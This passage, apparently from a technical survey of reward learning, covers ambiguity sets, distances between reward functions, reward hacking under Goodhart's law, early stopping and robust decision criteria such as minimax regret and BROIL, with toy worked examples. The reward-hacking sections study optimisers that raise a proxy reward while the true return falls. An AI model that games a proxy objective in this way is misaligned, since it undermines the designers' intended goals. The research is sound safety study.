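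A more direct approach is to ask for preferences between lotteries over trajectories. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such preferences determine a utility function, here the return, up to a positive scale and a constant. Every policy is a lottery over trajectories, so these preferences include the whole policy order. They don't determine the scale of the return, but comparisons from a labeller with Boltzmann noise would if β were known.

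### How much depends on the noise model

Noise is informative only if the labeller's mistakes depend on the difference in returns. Suppose the labeller chooses the worse trajectory 10% of the time, whatever the difference. The labeller then chooses the middle trajectory over the worst one 90% of the time, whether the middle one is worth 1 or 2, so the learner finds out only the ranking. Similarly, an expert who acts optimally but takes a completely random action one time in ten reveals no more than an optimal expert.

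A learner can also go wrong if the labeller's mistakes depend on the returns in a different way from the one it assumes. Suppose the true returns are 0, 1 and 3, but the labeller makes each choice as often as the Boltzmann model predicts for returns of 0, 2 and 3. Although the labeller prefers the better trajectory most of the time in every pair, the learner concludes that the middle trajectory is worth 2. It therefore chooses the safe action, which has an expected return of 1, over the alternative, which has an expected return of 1.5. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results rely heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

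The results also assume that the labeller judges every pair of trajectories repeatedly. With β = 1, a labeller makes a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons if the returns differ by 10, and about once in 160,000 if they differ by 12. Telling a difference of 10 from a difference of 12 by comparing the two trajectories directly would therefore take a huge number of answers. If there are trajectories with returns in between, the learner can use fewer answers by estimating the smaller differences and adding them up.

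### The ambiguity sets as constraints

Cells are convenient for describing unlimited data, but someone with only three demonstrations and a few comparisons needs to know which rewards fit that data. Lazzati and Metelli express each piece of data as a condition on the reward, and define the ambiguity set as the rewards that meet every condition.

| Data | Condition on R |
|---|---|
| Expert's policy π_E is optimal | J_R(π_E) = max over π of J_R(π) |
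| Expert is at most t below the optimum | J_R(π_E) ≥ max over π of J_R(π) − t |
| Expert maximises J plus an entropy bonus | π_E is the best policy for R with the bonus |
| Labeller prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ with frequency q (Boltzmann noise, β = 1) | G_R(ξ₁) − G_R(ξ₂) = ln(q / (1 − q)) |
| Labeller judges ξ₁ no better than ξ₂ | G_R(ξ₁) ≤ G_R(ξ₂) |
| Judge prefers policy π₁ to π₂ with frequency q (Boltzmann noise, β = 1) | J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) = ln(q / (1 − q)) |
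| Judge considers π₁ no better than π₂ | J_R(π₁) ≤ J_R(π₂) |

Lazzati and Metelli introduced direct comparisons of policies. For example, a person might watch videos of two drivers and say who drives better. Unlimited noiseless comparisons of all policies would reveal exactly the policy order.

Returns and expected returns are linear in the reward, so the conditions on returns and on J are linear equations or inequalities. For an optimal expert, there is one inequality for each alternative deterministic policy. If an expert demonstrates "fast, then repair" on the machine, and f, s, r and w are the rewards for running fast, running slowly, repairing and waiting, the conditions are

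4f + r ≥ 5s and 2f + 3r ≥ 5w.

The first condition compares the expert's policy with "slow", and the second compares it with "fast, then wait". The original rewards satisfy both, since 18 ≥ 15 and 4 ≥ −10. Together with upper and lower bounds on each reward, such conditions define a polytope of rewards, which is the form of ambiguity set that Regan and Boutilier use.

### The zero reward and the case for imitation

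Setting all four rewards to zero also satisfies both inequalities. Every policy is then optimal, so the zero reward fits any expert. Skalse and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so any action the expert never takes must be worse. They need this assumption to divide the rewards into cells, because a reward that fits every expert can't belong to just one cell. If the assumption is false, the learner may dismiss some optimal actions that the expert didn't use, but it won't mistake a suboptimal action for an optimal one.

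Without the assumption, optimising an arbitrary member of the ambiguity set guarantees nothing. An optimiser given the zero reward may return any policy, including "fast, then wait", which has a regret of 1.87 under the machine's original reward. Lazzati and Metelli give a worst case for a process with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their ambiguity set contains all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. In some environments, one of these rewards gives the expert a return of H and some other policy a return of 0, while a second reward makes all policies equally good. A learner who optimises the second reward may choose the policy that has a return of 0 under the first, and so lose H, the largest possible loss.

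According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and then optimise it. Some early methods avoided the zero reward by looking for a reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by a large margin.

The learner can avoid the problem by copying the expert, which doesn't require finding a reward. By definition, the expert's policy is optimal under every reward in the set, so its regret is always zero. Even if the expert isn't optimal, a copy with the same occupancies has the same J as the expert under every reward. If the expert is at most t below the optimum, so is the copy. An imperfect copy is also safe if it is close enough. For example, if its occupancies differ from the expert's by 0.1 in total and no reward is larger than 10 in size, its J differs by at most 1. Lazzati and Metelli note that some imitation algorithms can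 be understood in this way, because they minimise the largest shortfall from the expert's J over a set of rewards.

These guarantees require the copy to act in the same environment as the expert. Copying also repeats the expert's mistakes. A copy of the Boltzmann-rational expert who runs the machine fast 65% of the time has a regret of about 0.41. If the noise model is correct, optimising any reward that fits this expert's behaviour gives "fast, then repair", which has no regret. So whether it is better to copy the expert or optimise a learned reward depends on what kind of expert the learner has observed.

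If the data consist only of comparisons, there may be no expert to copy. If the labeller says only that one trajectory is no better than another, the zero reward is again in the ambiguity set, because it gives both trajectories a return of 0. A strict preference excludes the zero reward but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to it, and these can favour quite different policies.

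## How much is lost by optimising one candidate reward when another is true?

A designer often picks one reward from the ambiguity set and trains an agent on it. If another reward in the set is the true one, the loss is the regret of the agent's policy under the true reward. The loss is zero if the two rewards differ only by potential shaping, but it can be as large as the gap in true return between the best policy and the worst. To limit the loss in advance, the designer needs a measure of how much the two rewards differ.

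### The largest difference between entries

Suppose the rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by at most ε for every state and action. A policy's occupancies are non-negative and add up to 1/(1 − γ), so its expected return J differs between the two rewards by at most ε/(1 − γ).

Now let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the one the agent optimises, and let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies under each. Then

J₁(π₁) ≤ J₂(π₁) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J₂(π₂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J₁(π₂) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

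The first and last steps switch from one reward to the other, and the middle step holds because π₂ is the best policy under R₂. The regret of π₂ under the true reward is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues, in their work on STARC, prove this bound for any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). So even if training starts from an arbitrary policy and stops before finding the best one, the true J falls by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), as long as J₂ hasn't fallen.

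If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100. An error of ε = 0.1 then allows a loss of up to 20. This loss may be larger than it seems, because the policies available in a given environment rarely cover the full range of returns. If the best policy has a J of 60 and the worst has 45, even the worst policy loses only 15, so a bound of 20 excludes no policy.

The loss can be as large as the bound allows. For the machine, γ = 1/2, so the bound is 4ε. Suppose the operator's estimates are 0.3 too high for running slowly and 0.3 too low for running fast and for repairing. Under the estimates, "slow" and "fast, then repair" both have a J of 6.6, so an optimiser could choose "slow", which loses 1.2 under the true reward, exactly 4 × 0.3. The loss reaches the bound because the two policies never take the same action in the same state. In general, the loss is at most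 ε times the total difference between the two policies' occupancies. That total is only 1.33 for the two fast policies, so choosing the wrong one loses at most 1.33ε.

The largest difference between the entries of two rewards is often a poor guide to the loss. The shaped reward from earlier gives 2 for running fast where the original gives 5, so ε = 3 and the bound is 12. The actual loss is zero, and even the machine's worst policy has a regret of only 1.87. Conversely, a tiny reward and its negative are almost equal numerically but rank policies in opposite orders. The bound still holds because the regrets are also tiny, but an agent that optimises the wrong reward gets the lowest possible return under the true one.

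### Building a better distance

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions. These distances ignore differences that don't affect how the functions rank policies. Computing a STARC distance takes three steps.

The first step, canonicalisation, replaces each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards related by shaping and S'-redistribution. One way to do this is to fix any policy π, compute its expected return V(s) from each state, and replace R(s, a, s') with the average of

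R(s, a, s') + γV(s') − V(s)

over the next states. The result is how much the agent gains by taking action a once and otherwise following π. If π is "slow, then wait", the machine's expected return is 6 from the working state and −4 from the broken state. Running fast then becomes 5 + ½(½ · 6 − ½ · 4) − 6 = −0.5, and repairing becomes −2 + ½ · 6 + 4 = 5. Running slowly and waiting become 0, since π already takes those actions.

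The second step, normalisation, divides the standard version by a measure of its size, so that multiplying a reward by a positive constant makes no difference. A convenient measure is the gap between the highest and lowest J, because the best and worst policies then differ by exactly 1 under any reward. If the gap is zero, the standard version is zero everywhere and is left unchanged. The third step measures the distance between the two results, for instance as the largest difference between corresponding entries.

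| Machine's reward | Standard version: fast, repair | Gap in J | After normalisation | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | −0.5, 5 | 1.87 | −0.27, 2.68 | 0 |
| doubled | −1, 10 | 3.73 | −0.27, 2.68 | 0 |
| shaped | −0.5, 5 | 1.87 | −0.27, 2.68 | 0 |
| repair costs 2.1 | −0.5, 4.9 | 1.83 | −0.27, 2.68 | 0.006 |
| repair costs 6 | −0.5, 1 | 0.67 | −0.75, 1.5 | 1.18 |
| negative of original | 0.5, −5 | 1.87 | 0.27, −2.68 | 5.36 |

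For normalised rewards a distance d apart, the basic bound says the loss is at most 2d/(1 − γ) times the gap in J, which is 4d times the gap for the machine. If a repair costs 2.1 instead of 2, this limits the loss to about 0.04, compared with 0.4 using the raw entries. If a repair costs 6, the bound is several times the gap, which is too large to be useful. The two rewards do differ greatly here, since the slow policy's regret of 1.2 is 64% of the gap.

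### Sound and complete distances

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). With a sound distance, a small value guarantees a small loss. A distance is complete if there is also a constant L > 0 such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has

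J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

With a complete distance, a large value means that a large loss is possible. Every STARC distance is both sound and complete.

The upper bound follows from the argument we used for the machine. For the lower bound, policies with equal J lie on parallel lines across the polytope. If two rewards have different directions, their lines cross. Some small disc fits inside the polytope, and we can choose two opposite points on its edge that have equal return under R₂. The returns of these two policies differ under R₁, and the difference grows with the angle between the rewards.

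Any two distances that are both sound and complete differ by at most a constant factor in each direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve much on STARC. But the constants depend on the environment and may be far apart, so the choice between STARC distances can still matter a lot in practice.

Two earlier distances lack these guarantees. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in 2020. It removes shaping from both rewards by comparing each transition with others drawn at random, including some that can't occur, and then measures how strongly the resulting rewards correlate. It doesn't remove S'-redistribution. Suppose we take tiny copies of the machine's reward and its negative, then add 1,000 to both when a fast step leaves the machine working and subtract 1,000 from both when the step breaks it. These changes average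 out to zero, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders. Yet their EPIC distance is close to zero, because the large shared part dominates the correlation. EPIC does limit the loss relative to the size of the reward entries, but these can be huge even when all policies have nearly the same J. Its advantage is that this limit applies in every environment, because EPIC doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

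DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which Wulfe and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the transition probabilities. However, rewards for impossible transitions can still affect it, so it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way. Wulfe and colleagues didn't prove a regret bound for DARD.

### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, and blended random rewards in varying proportions so that some pairs were similar. For each pair, they found the best policy under each reward, measured its regret under the other as a fraction of the gap in J, and averaged the two regrets.

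| Distance (Euclidean norm throughout) | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| raw difference between the rewards | 0.304 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, with the canonicalisation described above | 0.856 |

The advantage of STARC depends partly on the choice of norm. The STARC distances in the test had correlations between 0.707 and 0.873. A version of DARD with different norms had a correlation of 0.861, and EPIC with an unsuitable pair of norms had one of 0.052. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that isn't a STARC distance because it removes shaping but not S'-redistribution. It weights each transition by its probability, which may have much the same effect as removing redistribution. The test also included only optimal policies, whereas the theorems cover every pair of policies.

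For larger problems, the designer can estimate STARC distances from samples without knowing the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, where a simulated robot arm has to touch a target. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is as expected, but the exact distance to the shaped copy is 0. The error probably comes from sampling noise, which doesn't cancel because the calculation adds up absolute differences. Such estimates can help a designer rank candidate rewards, but putting 0.90 into a regret bound would give a meaningless answer.

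### Why almost any two rewards conflict somewhere

Two rewards that order policies differently rank some pair of policies in opposite ways, unless one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same J. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved this for the set of all stochastic policies. They call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways, and unhackable otherwise.

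The reason is that some small step from a policy inside the polytope raises expected return under one reward and lowers it under the other. The same argument works for any set of policies that contains an open region, however small.

So the designer can't avoid conflicts by considering only good policies. Suppose the proxy reward gives 3.5 for running slowly and the true reward gives 3. "Fast, then repair" is the best policy under both. One agent follows it with probability 0.9 and "slow" otherwise, choosing once at the start. Another follows it with probability 0.95 and "fast, then wait" otherwise. The first has a J of 7.18 under the proxy and 7.08 under the true reward, and the second has 7.11 under both. The first policy is therefore better under the proxy and worse under the true reward, although both policies are within 0.12 of the optimum.

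The loss from the disagreement in this example is less than 0.03, which shows how strict the definition is. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive", because only a reward equivalent to the true one satisfies it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues defend it by arguing that nobody can reliably predict which policies an optimiser will visit. They suggest using learned rewards to help find a policy rather than as specifications to optimise, but accept that their conservative definition weakens this conclusion.

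The result changes if the agent can choose from only finitely many policies, because two rewards can then order the policies differently without reversing any pair. We can change the reward's direction just until two policies tie. For example, if the agent can choose only among the three deterministic policies, raising the reward for running slowly from 3 to 3.6 makes "slow" tie with "fast, then repair" at 7.2, and both still beat "fast, then wait".

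Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that every finite set of policies allows such a reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' occupancies do not all lie on one line. Along a line, any reward increases steadily, decreases steadily or stays constant, so two non-trivial rewards either agree completely or conflict.

Even with finitely many policies, it is easy to choose a bad proxy. In one of the original paper's examples, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic conflicts with the true reward, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom avoids any conflict. A proxy can also fail by ignoring differences in the rooms' values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally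 never conflicts with the true reward. But if the last is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two, and the proxy ranks cleaning the other two higher.

A designer who picks from a short list of finished models is choosing from a finite set. But training usually adjusts action probabilities gradually, so the stricter result applies.

### Why the true return can rise and then fall

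If a candidate reward is hackable, some change of policy raises the expected return under it and lowers the expected return under the true reward, but an optimiser may never make that change. Karwowski and colleagues studied what happens along the path that training is likely to take. Their work concerns Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people target it.

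The angle between two rewards within the plane of the polytope measures how far apart they are, and it is equivalent to a STARC distance up to constant factors. For the machine, the angle between the original reward and the one under which a repair costs 6 is about 34°.

Suppose a repair really costs 2 but costs 6 under the proxy. Training starts from a policy that chooses every action at random, and always changes the occupancies in the direction that raises the proxy J fastest. Inside the triangle, this is the direction of the proxy reward itself. It is less than 90° from the direction of the true reward, so the true J rises too. On this part of the path, the agent mostly learns to repair the machine instead of waiting.

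The path then reaches the edge of the triangle, where the agent never waits. It can't go any further in the proxy's direction, so it turns and follows the edge. As the agent runs the machine slowly more often to avoid repairs, the proxy J keeps rising but the true J starts to fall.

| Point on the path | Policy | Proxy J | True J |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | random | 5.71 | 6.29 |
| edge of the triangle | always repairs, runs fast 47% of the time | 5.79 | 6.63 |
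| end | slow | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The agent finishes with a lower true J than it started with. Had it stopped at the edge, it would have gained 0.35.

A turn can lower the true J only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the edge, here 22°. In larger problems the path can turn many times, and the true J can start falling at any turn that meets this condition. The proxy J also rises more and more slowly along the path, so more of each later step is sideways movement, which makes a fall in the true J more likely. Real training algorithms only approximate this path.

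Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the pattern occurs in grids, grids with a cliff, trees and random decision processes. They mixed each true reward with a second random reward to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true one. They computed policies that followed each proxy more and more closely and recorded the true J, which peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Larger angles between the proxy and the true reward tended to produce bigger drops and earlier peaks, but the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop. The number of states made no significant difference.

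The 19.3% figure is for randomly generated proxies, and proxies that people design may behave differently. Skalse, Howe and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising plausible, hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. A later section covers the same rise and fall in language models.

### Stopping before any candidate objects

If the designer knows that the true reward is within some angle θ of the proxy, a simple test can show when a training step becomes risky. Suppose a step changes the policy from π_A to π_B. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the step lowers J under at least one reward within θ of the proxy R₁ exactly when

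[J₁(π_B) − J₁(π_A)] / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin(θ) · ‖MR₁‖.

The left-hand side is the gain in proxy J per unit of distance that the occupancies move. MR₁ is the proxy's projection onto the plane of the polytope, and its length is the largest possible gain per unit of distance. The test works because a step lowers J under a reward only when the angle between the step and that reward is more than 90°. If the reward is within θ of the proxy, the step must then be more than 90° − θ from the proxy.

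The early-stopping rule ends training just before the first step that meets the inequality, so until then J has not fallen under any reward within θ. For the machine with θ = 34°, the threshold is about 0.23. The proxy J rises by 0.41 per unit inside the triangle and 0.15 along the edge, so the rule stops the agent at the edge, where the true J peaks. With θ = 20°, the threshold falls to 0.14 and training continues to the slow policy. This is safe if the 20° bound is correct, because every reward within 20° of this proxy also increases along the edge.

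If the path has the concave shape described above, with the proxy J rising ever more slowly, every later step would also lower J under some reward in the set. If the path doesn't have this shape, the rule may stop earlier than necessary but still prevents a drop. Using too small an angle is more serious, because the true reward may then lie outside the range the rule covers. In the worst case, the drop is as large as it would be without the rule.

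Stopping early can also limit improvement. If a repair does cost 6, the proxy is correct, and stopping at the edge leaves J at 5.79 instead of 6. The agent then misses almost three quarters of the improvement available from its starting policy. If the true cost is 2, the rule prevents a decline but doesn't lead the agent to the best policy, which has a J of 7.2.

In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop every time. On average it gave up about 10% of the true reward in random decision processes, 20% in trees, 30% to 40% in ordinary grids and 44% in grids with a cliff. Losses varied widely between runs. Half of the runs in random decision processes lost almost nothing, and in every type of environment, stopping early left the agent better off in some runs. Losses were generally smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The researchers knew both rewards and could calculate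 the angle, but a designer would have to estimate it, for example by asking experts to judge some behaviour. They would also need to estimate occupancies, which takes a lot of resources in large environments.

### Searching all policies for the best worst case

Early stopping only chooses among the policies on one training path. Karwowski and colleagues also show how to search the entire polytope for the policy with the highest worst-case J over all rewards within θ of the proxy, once each reward has been projected and scaled to the proxy's length. The best such policy maximises

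J₁(π) − tan(θ) · ‖MR₁‖ · ‖η⊥‖,

where η⊥ is the part of the projected occupancies at right angles to the proxy. The penalty discourages behaviour that the proxy gives no reason for, since some reward within θ may count that behaviour as harmful. At θ = 0 the penalty disappears and only the proxy matters. The penalised objective is concave on the polytope, so an optimiser that finds a local maximum has found the best policy overall.

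For the machine with θ = 34°, this method selects the table's policy that always repairs and runs fast 47% of the time. Early stopping selected the same policy from a random start, but its result can depend on the starting point. If training starts from "fast, then repair", early stopping stays there, because any move along the edge lowers J under the original reward.

Which policy has the highest worst-case J depends on the zero point and scale that projection gives to each reward. Under the two unprojected rewards alone, "slow" has a J of 6 whether a repair costs 2 or 6, while the mixed policy's J drops to 5.79 if a repair costs 6. "Slow" therefore has the higher worst-case J, although the machine and each reward's ranking of policies are unchanged.

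## How should a single policy be chosen against the whole set?

Bounds on the loss from optimising one candidate reward are useful if the designer favours that candidate. Often the designer has no favourite, and the agent must commit to one policy before anyone knows which candidate is true. In the three-action example, R1 gives 10 for a, 0 for b and 5 for c, while R2 gives 0, 6 and 4. A decision criterion ranks policies by combining each policy's results under all the candidates into one score. Several reasonable criteria exist, and they select quite different policies.

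### The average, the worst case and the largest regret

The simplest criterion is the average of J over the candidate rewards. With equal weights, a averages (10 + 0)/2 = 5, b averages 3 and c averages 4.5, so the agent always takes a. If R2 is the true reward, the agent's J is 0 and its regret is 6.

Maximin selects the policy whose lowest J over the ambiguity set is highest. Among the single actions, that is c, whose J is 5 under R1 and 4 under R2. Taking b some of the time raises J under R2 but lowers it under R1. If the agent takes c with probability p and b otherwise, J is 5p under R1 and 6 − 2p under R2. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 6/7, where both are 30/7, or about 4.29.

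To check that no other policy does better, suppose that R1 has probability 2/7 and R2 has probability 5/7. Then b and c both average 30/7, and a averages 20/7. No policy can average more than 30/7, and a policy's lowest J can't be higher than its average.

Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret over the ambiguity set is smallest. Always taking c has a regret of 5 under R1 and 2 under R2, so the agent should reduce the larger regret by sometimes taking a. If it takes c with probability p and a otherwise, the regrets are 5p under R1 and 6 − 4p under R2. They are equal at p = 2/3, where both are 10/3, or about 3.33. The same kind of check, with a probability of 4/9 for R1, shows that no policy has a smaller largest regret.

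| Policy | J under R1 | J under R2 | Average J | Lowest J | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a (average) | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| always b | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| always c | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |
| c 6/7, b 1/7 (maximin) | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 5.71 |
| c 2/3, a 1/3 (minimax regret) | 6.67 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 3.33 |

The two worst-case criteria lead away from c in different directions. Maximin adds some b because c has its lowest J under R2. Minimax regret adds some a because c has more regret under R1, where the agent could have had 10.

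Both criteria select random policies. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) note that hedging against several possibilities generally requires randomness. If the agent must always take the same action, both criteria select c. The random policies' guarantees apply to J, which averages over the agent's random choices. For example, the maximin policy takes b one time in seven, and it earns nothing on those occasions if R1 is true.

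### Why an average over rewards ignores their spread

Suppose the designer has a probability distribution over rewards, and let R̄ be the mean reward, which gives each state and action its average over the distribution. For a policy π with occupancies η,

E[J_R(π)] = E[Σ η(s, a) R(s, a)] = Σ η(s, a) E[R(s, a)] = J_R̄(π).

The middle step works because J is linear in the reward and the occupancies don't depend on the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this the mean-reward reduction. A designer who maximises average J can therefore replace the distribution with R̄ and solve an ordinary decision problem. In the example, R̄ gives 5 for a, 3 for b and 4.5 for c. If a were worth 1,000 or −990 with equal probability, R̄ would be the same and the agent would still always take a. Such a designer is risk-neutral, so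 the spread of the candidates doesn't affect the choice.

The policy with the highest average J also has the lowest average regret. A policy's average regret is the average of the best attainable J under each candidate reward, minus the policy's average J, and the first term is the same for every policy.

The reduction fails if the agent can observe its rewards and adapt. An agent that plays the three-action game repeatedly could try action a once, see whether it earns 10 or 0, and take the best action from then on. Its occupancies would then depend on the reward, and it could exploit differences between the candidate rewards.

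The best action depends on the weights as well as the rewards. If R1 has probability w, a averages 10w, b averages 6 − 6w and c averages 4 + w. The best action is b when w is below 2/7, c when w is between 2/7 and 4/9, and a above that. These boundaries are the probabilities we used to check the worst-case policies. At 2/7 the agent is indifferent between b and c, the two actions that maximin mixes, and at 4/9 it is indifferent between a and c. The match follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games, which implies that, for any finite list of candidates, each worst-case policy is also among the best policies for some set of weights. So a worst-case criterion does use a prior, the least favourable one, which need not resemble anyone's beliefs.

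Sometimes the distribution describes a population rather than the designer's uncertainty. If half the users of a language model have reward R1 and half have R2, always taking action a gives half of them 10 and the others 0, a difference that can't be seen from the average of 5.

### Percentiles and conditional value at risk

A designer with a distribution over rewards can still be cautious. *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (Delage and Mannor, 2007) proposed a percentile criterion as a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The designer chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, and looks for the policy that gives the highest y such that J is at least y with 95% probability. This y is also called the value at risk.

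The criterion has a simple form if the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean R̄ and covariance matrix Σ. A policy's J is then also normal, since it is a weighted sum of the rewards, and its variance is ηᵀΣη. So the criterion maximises

y = J_R̄(π) − z √(ηᵀΣη),

where z is about 1.64 for 95% confidence and 1.28 for 90%. For example, suppose the machine's reward for running fast has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the operator knows the other rewards. The J of "fast, then repair" has a mean of 7.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. At 90% confidence, y is about 6.17, which beats the slow policy's certain 6. At 95%, y is about 5.88, so the slow policy wins.

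*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) calls it a practical advantage that y is a high-confidence lower bound on the true return. Regan and Boutilier object that the percentile approach is not fully Bayesian and does not bound performance. They want a bound that holds for every reward in the ambiguity set, whereas y can fail one time in twenty even if the distribution is right. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) points out another limitation, that the method needs the precise distribution as an input.

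A percentile also doesn't measure how bad the excluded cases are. If R1 has probability 0.96 and R2 has probability 0.04, always taking action a has a J of 10 with more than 95% probability, so the criterion selects that policy. It would still be selected if the reward for action a under R2 were −1,000 instead of 0.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average J over the worst 5% of cases (or whatever share the designer chooses). For the policy that always takes a, the worst 5% consists of the 4% of cases where R2 is true and another 1% where R1 is true. Its CVaR is therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. If R2 gave −1,000 for a, the CVaR would be −798. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a definition that works for any distribution, including a list of samples:

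CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E[max(σ − J, 0)] / (1 − α) },

where α is the confidence level. The number σ is a threshold, and the expression subtracts the average shortfall below it, magnified by 1/(1 − α). For the policy that always takes a, the best threshold is 10, which gives 10 − (0.04 × 10)/0.05 = 2, as before. CVaR is also easier to optimise than a percentile, for reasons that the next section explains.

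### BROIL

Brown and colleagues argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road should treat it as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern has much less to lose. Even for a car, too much caution leads to absurd behaviour, such as never merging onto a busy motorway. Their method, BROIL, therefore maximises a mixture of the two scores:

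λ · (average J) + (1 − λ) · (CVaR of J).

The designer cares only about the average when λ = 1 and only about the bad cases when λ = 0. In the three-action example with equal probabilities, the CVaR over the worst half of cases, or any smaller share, is the lowest J. BROIL then selects the policy that always takes a if λ is above 8/9, the policy that always takes c if λ is between 4/7 and 8/9, and the maximin policy if λ is below 4/7.

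In their first experiment, Brown and colleagues used a prior and no demonstrations. A factory's machines age through four states, and in each state the operator can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but the cost distribution has a long tail that grows as a machine ages. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and computed the CVaR over the worst 1%. With λ = 1, the operator never replaces anything, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. With λ = 0, the operator always replaces parts in the oldest state and sometimes does so in the two states before it. Intermediate values did much better in the worst cases and only slightly worse on average. These policies depend on the assumed tail, which a factory with few records of expensive breakdowns would have trouble checking.

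The second experiment used a grid of white and red cells with unknown penalties. The single demonstration stayed on white cells and didn't start where crossing red would shorten the route, so the learner couldn't tell how bad red was. The policy for the mean reward took the shortcut through red. The policy that maximised CVaR alone also crossed one red cell, because in some samples white cells had large penalties too, which added up over a long detour.

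Brown and colleagues also tried replacing J with the policy's J minus the demonstrator's, which they call baseline regret. The most cautious policy then avoided red entirely. The worst cases are now the rewards that penalize red heavily, since the demonstrator never went there. Penalties for white cells matter less because the demonstrator incurred them too.

Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with two existing methods, one that maximises the worst case relative to the demonstrator and one that is risk-neutral. BROIL did better than either method on both average return and CVaR. But they scored every policy on the same reward samples that BROIL had optimised over, so the result shows that BROIL does better on its own objective than methods with other objectives do. It doesn't show how the policies would fare if the samples misrepresented the true reward. Brown and colleagues acknowledge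 that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

### Constants and scale

Adding 5 to every entry of R1 leaves its policy order unchanged but changes the maximin policy. The rewards become 15 for a, 5 for b and 10 for c. If the agent takes c with probability p and b otherwise, J is now 5 + 5p under R1 and still 6 − 2p under R2. These are equal at p = 1/7, so the maximin policy takes b with probability 6/7 and c with probability 1/7. Its regret under R1 is 9.29, compared with 5.71 for the previous maximin policy.

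If we add 6 or more to R1, J is never lower under R1 than under R2, so the maximin policy always takes b, the best action under R2. If we subtract 10 or more, the policy always takes a.

This is a practical problem for learned rewards. If R1 and R2 are reward models fitted to comparisons of replies to the same prompt, R1 and R1 + 5 fit the comparisons equally well, but the maximin policy depends on which is used. CVaR over a set of fitted models has the same weakness.

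Regret doesn't change, so minimax regret selects the same policy as before. It is equivalent to applying maximin after shifting each candidate so that its best J is zero, which in the example means subtracting 10 from R1 and 6 from R2. The policy order and the scale of each reward fully determine these constants.

Regret depends on the scale of the reward, which is often unknown for learned rewards. Doubling R2 doubles every regret under it. If the agent takes c with probability p and a otherwise, its regrets are then 5p under R1 and 12 − 8p under R2, which are equal at p = 12/13. The minimax-regret policy now takes c with probability 12/13 instead of 2/3, because taking a when R2 is correct produces twice as much regret as before.

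A possible repair is to divide the regret under each candidate by the gap between the highest and lowest J under that candidate, which is the measure of size we used to normalise rewards for STARC. The gaps are 10 and 6. If a policy takes c with probability p and a otherwise, its normalised regrets are p/2 and 1 − 2p/3. Both are about 0.43 when p = 6/7.

| Criterion | Original rewards | 5 added to R1 | R2 doubled |
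|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | always a | always a | always c |
| Maximin | c 6/7, b 1/7 | b 6/7, c 1/7 | c 10/13, a 3/13 |
| Minimax regret | c 2/3, a 1/3 | c 2/3, a 1/3 | c 12/13, a 1/13 |
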